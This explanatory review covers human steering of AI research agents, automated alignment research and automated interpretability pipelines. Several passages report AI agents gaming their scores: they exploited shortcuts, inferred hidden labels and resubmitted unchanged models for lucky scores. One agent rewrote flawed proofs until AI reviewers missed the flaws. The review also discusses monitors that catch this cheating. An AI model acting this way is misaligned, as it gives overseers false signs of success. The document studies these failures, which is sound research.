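Guidance before the experiment raised the score of valid papers by about 0.3 points, guidance after it by about 1, and guidance at both times by more than 3. The O-ring model predicts this pattern, because careful interpretation adds little if the experiment was badly designed.

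Guidance can help, as it did on a topic where the system had to compare ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Without guidance, all eight methods it tested had an error of zero, and the system wrote the paper anyway. An automatic check for invented numbers did not flag the zeros because they were real measurements. In the guided run, the instructions included a check that the methods gave different results. The system then produced a usable comparison and scored 8 instead of 4.

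Those instructions came from a script, not from a person reacting to the work. *Agon* (2026), a paper on another research system, points out that this is different from having someone challenge the system throughout the project. The script shows what good advice can do at the right moment, but a researcher watching many projects might not notice the zeros.

The scores may also be unreliable. In the example, the score came from the system's own final quality check, which was one of the six points where the guided run received advice. AI judges can also give higher scores than people do. Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1, while people gave them 3.8.

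Chance probably explains some of the differences in the table. Guidance at all 23 stages included the guidance at the six key decisions, and at most other stages it only approved the work. Yet the average score was 2 points lower than with guidance at the six decisions alone. Liu and colleagues think the approvals added noise, but each average comes from one run per topic and at most ten topics. When they let the unguided system try each topic three times and kept the best attempt, its average rose from 4.0 to 5.6. That increase is about half the gain from guidance at the six key decisions. A fair test of steering should therefore give the unguided system extra attempts.

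In *PaperClaw* (2026), an AI judge gave the same score, 7.0, to an autonomous paper and a human-steered one, though they were on different topics. A separate autonomous draft that had stalled without any measured results scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* therefore suggests that people help most by rescuing stalled runs, which is plausible, but three papers are too few to establish it.

### What steered systems have achieved

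The most impressive results come from systems that worked with expert users, but these studies had no comparison group. Google's *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes agents that take a scientist's goal and existing evidence, propose hypotheses and improve them through a tournament. Laboratory experiments confirmed some of the system's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, with existing drugs and combinations of drugs. This is a stronger check than most AI scientist systems have had, but the experiments were in vitro, so they don't show that the drugs would help patients. They also don't show how much the scientists' steering contributed.

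*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what users do. In this Google system, a mathematician first agrees on the question and goals with a coordinating agent. Other agents then work on the goals in parallel, reviewer agents look for mistakes, and the coordinator asks the mathematician for help when the work stalls.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems. The question was whether every finite group has a finite list of defining rules such that dropping any one of them would make the group infinite. The system produced a proof, and one of its AI reviewers found a gap. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, Lackenby generalised it, and a final AI review found two small errors for him to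 fix.

Two other users helped mainly at the start. Gergely Bérczi wrote a note with background, known methods and a hint from an earlier AI experiment. The system then produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper came out. Semon Rezchikov supplied relevant papers and agreed on a precise statement of his problem, and the system found a lemma that essentially solved it. He also valued learning quickly that another idea was a dead end, since he might otherwise have spent a week on it.

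These cases show that steering can work, but not how often. Zheng and colleagues chose them from a small group of early users and acknowledge that others found the system less effective. They also report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes rewrites the argument until the reviewer agents no longer notice the flaw, and the result can be hard for people to untangle too.

In a test reported in May 2026, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while the Gemini model it is built on scored 19%. This is the system's best-known result, but it doesn't measure steering, because the system ran in a special mode that accepted no human input after the question. The gain therefore came from organising the agents and giving them more computing power.

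Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, needs people only at the beginning and the end. A scientist provides a dataset and a goal, and the system alternates between analysing data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without showing them the code or papers behind the statements.

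| Type of statement | Share that was accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting data and literature together) | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

This suggests that human judges are most needed to check syntheses, although the percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were syntheses. With a sample that small, the true accuracy for syntheses could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. In one report on cooled mouse brains, Kosmos tried to rule out an explanation using chemical levels from a single moment, when it should have used measurements over time. An expert can catch this kind of mistake without redoing the analysis.

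Mitchener and colleagues also report that scientists who worked with Kosmos thought one long run did as much research as they would do in about six months. This estimate has the same weakness as other self-reported estimates of uplift.

### Where agents fail on their own

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents working without human steering. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given before. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper fit for a top conference.

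The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with help only on a bug in the software that ran them. The collaborators study AI agents, but nine of the 11 who answered the question had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The original authors then graded the papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own. The trouble came when those ideas met their first difficulties:

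- The agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, set out to argue that no such detector could exist.
- They made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
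- They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions, although it spent its money too quickly instead.

These are failures of research judgment, and a person might have corrected some of them in minutes by telling the agent to find a better dataset or return to its first idea. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't run a version with a person, so their experiment doesn't show whether steering would have helped. After pilot runs, they told the agents to explore for longer before choosing an approach, but the agents still settled on one too early. General instructions weren't enough, so a person would probably have to respond to what the agent is doing at the time.

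Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the expert reviews and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. The new experiment would be the best test of steering so far if it included a version in which a researcher advises the agent for an hour a day, particularly if other experts graded the papers blind.

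### Can people pick the best ideas in advance?

People could also steer by choosing among ideas before anyone does the work, as in Leike's early proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested how well judgments of written ideas match reviews of the finished projects. They randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers scored the results. The table uses figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which analyses the study.

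| Measure | Change in score for AI ideas | Change in score for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

When reviewers judged the proposals, they expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones (6.00 against 4.83). After people had carried out the ideas, the AI ones scored lower (4.13 against 4.78), though that difference could be due to chance. Someone who chose ideas by reading the proposals would have favoured the AI ones without getting better results.

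Newer models may have better ideas, but ideas will probably still be hard to judge on paper, because reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work before they can see any results. AI makes it easier to test many ideas before choosing among them, since a mixed team could have agents run a small trial of each one. A person would still have to decide whether each trial was fair, because the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned good ideas after bad trials.

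### Which kinds of steering have evidence behind them?

| What the person does | Evidence of a benefit |
|---|---|
| Sets the goal and supplies background | Assumed. Users credit it, but these studies don't isolate its effect. |
| Chooses among written ideas | Assumed. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' preference for AI ideas didn't survive execution. |
| Corrects the design and the claims midway | Measured, but in one small study with live people and one with a script. |
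| Approves every stage | Measured, with little sign of an advantage over three checkpoints. |
| Judges the finished work | People find faults that AI reviewers miss or underrate. Whether the research then improves is assumed. |

Another measurable form of guidance is giving the system a method. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tests this with tasks at four levels, which separate agents that can follow a given method from those that can choose one and build the whole workflow themselves. A more common claim is that people can quickly fix errors that a system can't detect. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which is about agents that run studies with human participants, makes this claim but doesn't measure the benefit.

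The published record probably makes steering look better than it is. Most reports come from the systems' own developers, who chose which discoveries to highlight, and case studies rarely cover scientists who gave up after a disappointing session. Failed autonomous runs can also go unreported, so it is hard to say how much selective reporting distorts the comparison between steered and unsteered systems.

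If the people on a human–AI team have little time, they will probably do best for now to focus on the design of the experiment and the claims drawn from the results. Approving every step takes far more attention, and there is little evidence so far that it produces better research.

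## Does human direction improve automated alignment research?

In two studies published in 2026, Anthropic let AI agents do alignment research without anyone steering them midway, and compared agents that received some direction at the start with agents that received none. Broad starting points helped in the first study, but detailed ideas from human researchers made no difference in the second. In both, people chose the problem and built the measure of success, which probably mattered more than their ideas about methods.

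### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is about training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. This stands in for supervising superintelligence, where people would be the weak teachers. The teacher was a language model about an eighth the size of the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

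The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 combined hours of work and cost about $18,000.

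The agents had large advantages over the two people. At eight hours a day, the people would have worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which in effect let them practise on the test.

The agents' results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with its settings retuned, reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter still double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

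The researchers also tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They tried only a simple version of one method, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models. But Wen and colleagues conclude that these ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents found them.

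Some agents also reward hacked, meaning they raised the score through shortcuts that did not achieve what the score was meant to measure. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out some of the hidden correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

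None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers caught and disqualified the entries, but they couldn't do this from the score alone. They had to judge whether a high-scoring method had solved the problem or avoided it.

### What the starting points did

In the run that reached 0.97, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents started without directions. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and ended at a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

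So the starting points raised the PGR by about 0.3. This is a large difference, but it comes from one team in each condition, and two teams with identical instructions might also have reached noticeably different PGRs.

More detailed guidance seems to have hurt results. During development, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none, because the workflow led them to run full experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea. Agents given a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also did much worse than agents given vague directions. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns across many development runs but didn't test them at full scale.

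People proposed directions for this research, chose a problem with a clear score, removed patterns in the data that agents could exploit, and caught the hacks that remained. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes proposing directions as the only meaningful human role, which leaves out the rest of this work.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which covers ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. They include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time:

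1. Four agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Five research agents read the survey and one another's results. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's behaviour. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The research agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
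5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents. They then start again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closes on three to five safety benchmarks. It is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. One more safety benchmark stays hidden from the agents.

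The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

However, the check on general ability is weak, because a method can lower a score by roughly 11 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues disclose in an appendix that instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods and fell by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Some of the models may have become safer partly by becoming less useful.

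The agents cheated less visibly than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning.

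A smaller experiment came closer to alignment bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released version.

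### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The table shows how much of the safety gap the best human idea and the agents' best method each closed.

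| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best method | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% (failed the ability check) | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

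The agents won on all seven, but the researchers never got to test their ideas. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could see the score and fix the method, whereas a researcher with the same problem scored zero. This may be why all nine ideas for social bias and reward hacking scored zero. A fairer contest would give the researchers several days, the same scoring program and help with the code.

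The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the best one would score about 8 points too high. Luck on that scale could account for more than half of the agents' 14-point lead on deception, but it can't explain a result of 67% against 10% on jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The study supports the first two parts of this proposal but didn't test whether human refinement improves the agents' methods.

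It did test whether human ideas make a good starting point. In 30 new runs, the agents began with one of the human ideas. They had to implement it faithfully first but could later change or drop it if something else worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

Giving a team several ideas at once didn't help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven five-agent teams in which each agent had a different human idea, seven in which all the agents shared one, and seven with no human idea. The unguided teams scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

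### Why directions helped in April and ideas didn't in August

The agents may have learned little from the human ideas in August. Every run began with a survey of published human research, so Chen and colleagues say the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

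In April, the starting points were useful mainly because they kept nine agents from all trying the same thing. They gave the agents areas to explore without specifying a method. The human ideas in August were fully specified methods. Teams with five different ideas explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods, their methods were no more varied than those of the other teams.

Variety may also have mattered less in August. Teams kept improving even as their methods became slightly less varied, probably because the published techniques were already a good base to build on. On the April problem, the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the August agents also ran on a newer model. Giving those agents vague directions would help to distinguish between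 the explanations.

There is better evidence that how people build the measure matters. In one check, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two benchmarks the team had never worked on, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. An agent that saw only the first result would report a success. In the main runs, people had avoided this problem by choosing several different benchmarks and hiding one.

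Neither study tested human correction partway through the work, which is the form of direction best supported by experiments on AI scientist systems. The evidence against human direction therefore covers only ideas that people supply at the start, on problems where an agent can quickly see how well each attempt worked.

### Can a model choose the next step better than a researcher?

Anthropic has also compared human and AI judgment in the middle of research. For *When AI builds itself*, it looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the human's step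 or the model's was better.

At moments chosen because the researcher had erred, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best model by April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic reports in a footnote that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one.

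These two figures give a rough idea of how the model would do across a whole session. If researchers take a detour at one decision in five and the other decisions are like the 127 strong moments, the model would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would match the researchers only if they took a detour at about two-thirds of their decisions.

Both figures depend on a judge that had access to the outcome of the human's step, which had produced nothing useful in the first set and had worked well in the second. Nobody tried the model's suggestions. This probably makes the model look too good in the first set and too bad in the second. Claude may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20% shows that it doesn't always do so. The rise from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy because both models were tested on the same moments.

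A model that often finds a way out of a detour is useful as a second opinion. But researchers don't know when they are on a detour, so they may still rely on the model too much or too little.

### Can volume replace judgment?

People with good research taste sense which ideas will work before trying them. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Their agents succeeded with many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic likewise suggests that agents might find by "brute force" what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

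When tests are cheap and reliable, trying many weaker ideas can work better than trying a few stronger ones. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. Six ideas from the researcher have a 74% chance of including at least one that works, while 150 from the agent have a 95% chance. Trying 150 ideas is realistic because an agent in August cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

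Now suppose that the test also approves 5% of the ideas that don't work. On average, the researcher's six ideas lead to about 1.4 approvals, of which 83% are sound, while the agent's 150 ideas lead to about ten approvals, of which only 29% are sound. The agent still has more good ideas in total, so trying many ideas can make up for poor judgment about which ones to try, but someone now needs better judgment to tell which of the approved ideas work.

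There are signs of this in the August study. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places in the ranking for two failures. Petri is an automated auditing tool that rates a model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Model tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| After a method from the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| After the top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

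A method with a middling benchmark score brought almost all of the improvement in the model's behaviour. The best method scored higher on the benchmark, but the model behaved about the same in the audit. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure and leave open whether this pattern holds. If it does, much of the later search improved the score more than the behaviour.

Agents can make many attempts only if each one is quick, too. In August, each attempt took about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. If each trial took two days, five agents would need 60 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. And if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

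Both studies involved crisp tasks, which Anthropic chose because they suit automation. Many fuzzy tasks have no score that separates good attempts from bad. On fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, Bowkis and colleagues expect the surviving mistakes to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzy work too, but the one method it has tried on a production model brought no clear gain.

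For the honesty project, these results suggest letting agents search for the training method while people work on the test. The team would need several different ways of provoking false reports, including at least one the agents never see, and a check that the model isn't just recognising impossible tasks. Wen and colleagues similarly think the field's main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can't satisfy by overfitting.

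## How do people and models divide the work of interpretability?

Even well-designed benchmarks only show how a model behaves. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It could help where behaviour is ambiguous, for example when a model may be honest only because it has recognised a test.

Interpretability is the part of alignment research where people and AI have the most developed division of labour. Models write descriptions of millions of a network's internal parts, far more than people could read, while people choose what to study and decide what the descriptions mean. Researchers rely on automatic scores to tell good descriptions from bad ones, but a high score is weaker evidence of a good description than it seems.

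### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each token. Researchers want to know what makes each neuron active, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

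*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. A person spending five minutes on each neuron would have needed about 13 years of full-time work. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the activations, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real ones.

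OpenAI, where the team worked, presented this as a step towards automating alignment research, but the results were modest. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. GPT-4 also explained neurons worse than people did.

Researchers have since moved from neurons to features. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations in one layer as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for a single thing, such as feminine pronouns. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model has 131,000 features for a single layer, with only a few dozen active on a typical token. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

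### The pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system for labelling features, which other researchers now use. With the human work that usually follows, the process looks like this:

1. **Collect examples.** A program runs the model on ten million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
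2. **Write an explanation.** A language model reads 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common.
3. **Predict.** A language model uses the explanation to make predictions about other passages. In a "detection" test, it decides whether each passage activates the feature. In a "fuzzing" test, it decides whether someone has marked the right tokens.
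4. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations. Guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.
5. **Select.** People examine the features that bear on their question and correct the labels.
6. **Intervene.** Researchers strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs, and check whether its output changes as the explanation implies.

The table shows steps 2 to 4 for two features from the paper. For each, the explaining model wrote one explanation from the passages that activated the feature most strongly and another from the whole range of activating passages.

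| Feature | Passages used | Explanation (shortened) | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | Something that separates or protects one thing from another | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Separation in space or time, or the words "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Food" | Strongest | Food, or events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Food" | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession | 0.57 | 0.54 |

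Paulo and colleagues usually test an explanation on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. On this test, the first "buffer" explanation would get 148 of 200 passages right in detection, and the second would get 186. The first sounds more sensible but misses the television series *Buffy*. For "food", the wider range of passages hid the pattern. Passages from the whole range give better explanations on average, and researchers can use the score to find the exceptions.

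A researcher reading the better "buffer" explanation might also notice that a feature active for both protective zones and Buffy the vampire slayer is probably responding partly to the letters "buff". Whether that matters depends on why she is studying the feature.

Explaining features has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, the research group behind the system, estimates that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the money is spent on checking the explanations. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million explanations cost about $200 to write and $6,800 to score by fuzzing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used the same system on 540 features, reports spending $5 on explanations and $45 on scores.

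When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings matched the scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of features, but the score for any one feature could easily be wrong. One explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognise a correctly marked "is", but it couldn't predict which passages would activate the feature.

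Free-form descriptions of features can also be vague and inconsistent. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models describe features in a small structured language instead. These descriptions were as accurate as ordinary prose and more consistent, and they helped people understand what a feature does.

### Good scores on a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores distinguish trained models from random ones in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, which left the models unable to write a sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these models and ran the usual pipeline. On the largest model, the fuzzing results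 for the random and trained versions overlapped. On the smallest models, the random versions did worse.

Part of the reason is probably that even a random network starts from the same numbers each time it processes the word "cat". A feature can therefore be active on "cat" every time, which makes "the word cat" an accurate explanation of it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell to about the level of guessing, though the researchers leave the full cause open.

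Heap and colleagues largely accept that the explanations were correct, because the features were active where the explanations predicted. They argue that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find something more in trained models, but they leave that possibility open. Their experiments cover only one family of models and one explaining model.

The scores can still help identify a useless autoencoder, even though they may not show that the underlying model has learned nothing. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, features from an autoencoder that had never been trained had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one.

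Heap and colleagues found that trained models are easier to tell from random ones by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads across tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rises in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In random models, features stay tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. They recommend using measures like this and routinely comparing results with those from a random model.

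A more basic weakness is that the usual scores measure correlation. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help count sentences, and the explanation "active on full stops" would fit either role. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the explanations implied.

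Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a feature because its score is low. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words to do with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6 because the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. They therefore also score explanations by intervention, which means strengthening a feature and measuring how much easier it becomes to guess the explanation from the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

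### Agents that run their own experiments

In the basic pipeline, the explaining model reads the examples it is given and can't ask for others. Newer agents design experiments to test their first guess. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to study circuits, groups of components that perform a task together (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026).

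In their best-known task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". People chose the task and listed the components in the circuit. For each component, the agent studied the existing results, proposed three to five hypotheses and ran new experiments, such as replacing the component's output with the one it produces for a different sentence. It made about 14 tool calls per component before settling on an explanation. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

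The agent's analyses of six circuits compared fairly well with published human analyses but didn't consistently match the experts' work. The agent also did no better than Claude did when asked once to interpret a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues think the comparison hides the agent's main advantage, because it measures only the final answer, not the work of testing it.

The comparison had other problems. Claude could recite the published circuit for the Mary and John task, including the exact components, without running any experiments. To see whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into its experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than about 70% of the results, but then it dropped sharply, so memory can't explain everything. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component as attending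 to the previous token, yet on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used these swaps to score groupings of components from −1 to 1. A higher score means components resemble others in their own group more than those in other groups. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the experts' scored 0.02 to 0.21.

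The agent's best attempt beat the experts on three of the five tasks, so a team could run the agent many times and use the swap test to pick the best attempt. Some of that advantage would be luck, because the team would be choosing the highest of many scores. The test also checks only whether components belong together, so the explanation of a coherent group could still be wrong.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026) describes InterpAgent, a newer system that users direct in ordinary language. It finds features, revises its hypotheses about them and tests those hypotheses by intervention. It also records the experiments and results for each hypothesis, so a person can inspect how it reached an explanation instead of seeing only a score. So far its interventions change one feature at a time, and tracing how features work together is planned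 but not yet done.

### From features to a mechanism

People did much of that work by hand in circuit tracing, a method developed at Anthropic (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Researchers replace parts of a model with more interpretable features that imitate them, then graph how the features influence one another on a single prompt. A program removes the least important parts of the graph, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

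In one example, a model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. On this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped the three into what they call a supernode. They did the same for the other words and arrived at a readable mechanism in which each word activates features for its first letter, and these features combine into "say DAG".

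The right way to group a model's features depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. Three features that belong together for one prompt might belong in different groups for a prompt about electronics. Ameisen and colleagues found that no automated method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. They sometimes started from automatic labels for the features, but generally found human labels more reliable.

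The researchers then tested the mechanism by changing the model's features. Reversing the "Digital" features weakened the features for "say DA", as the graph predicted. In another test, they suppressed the features for the final digit 6 while a model added 36 and 59. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

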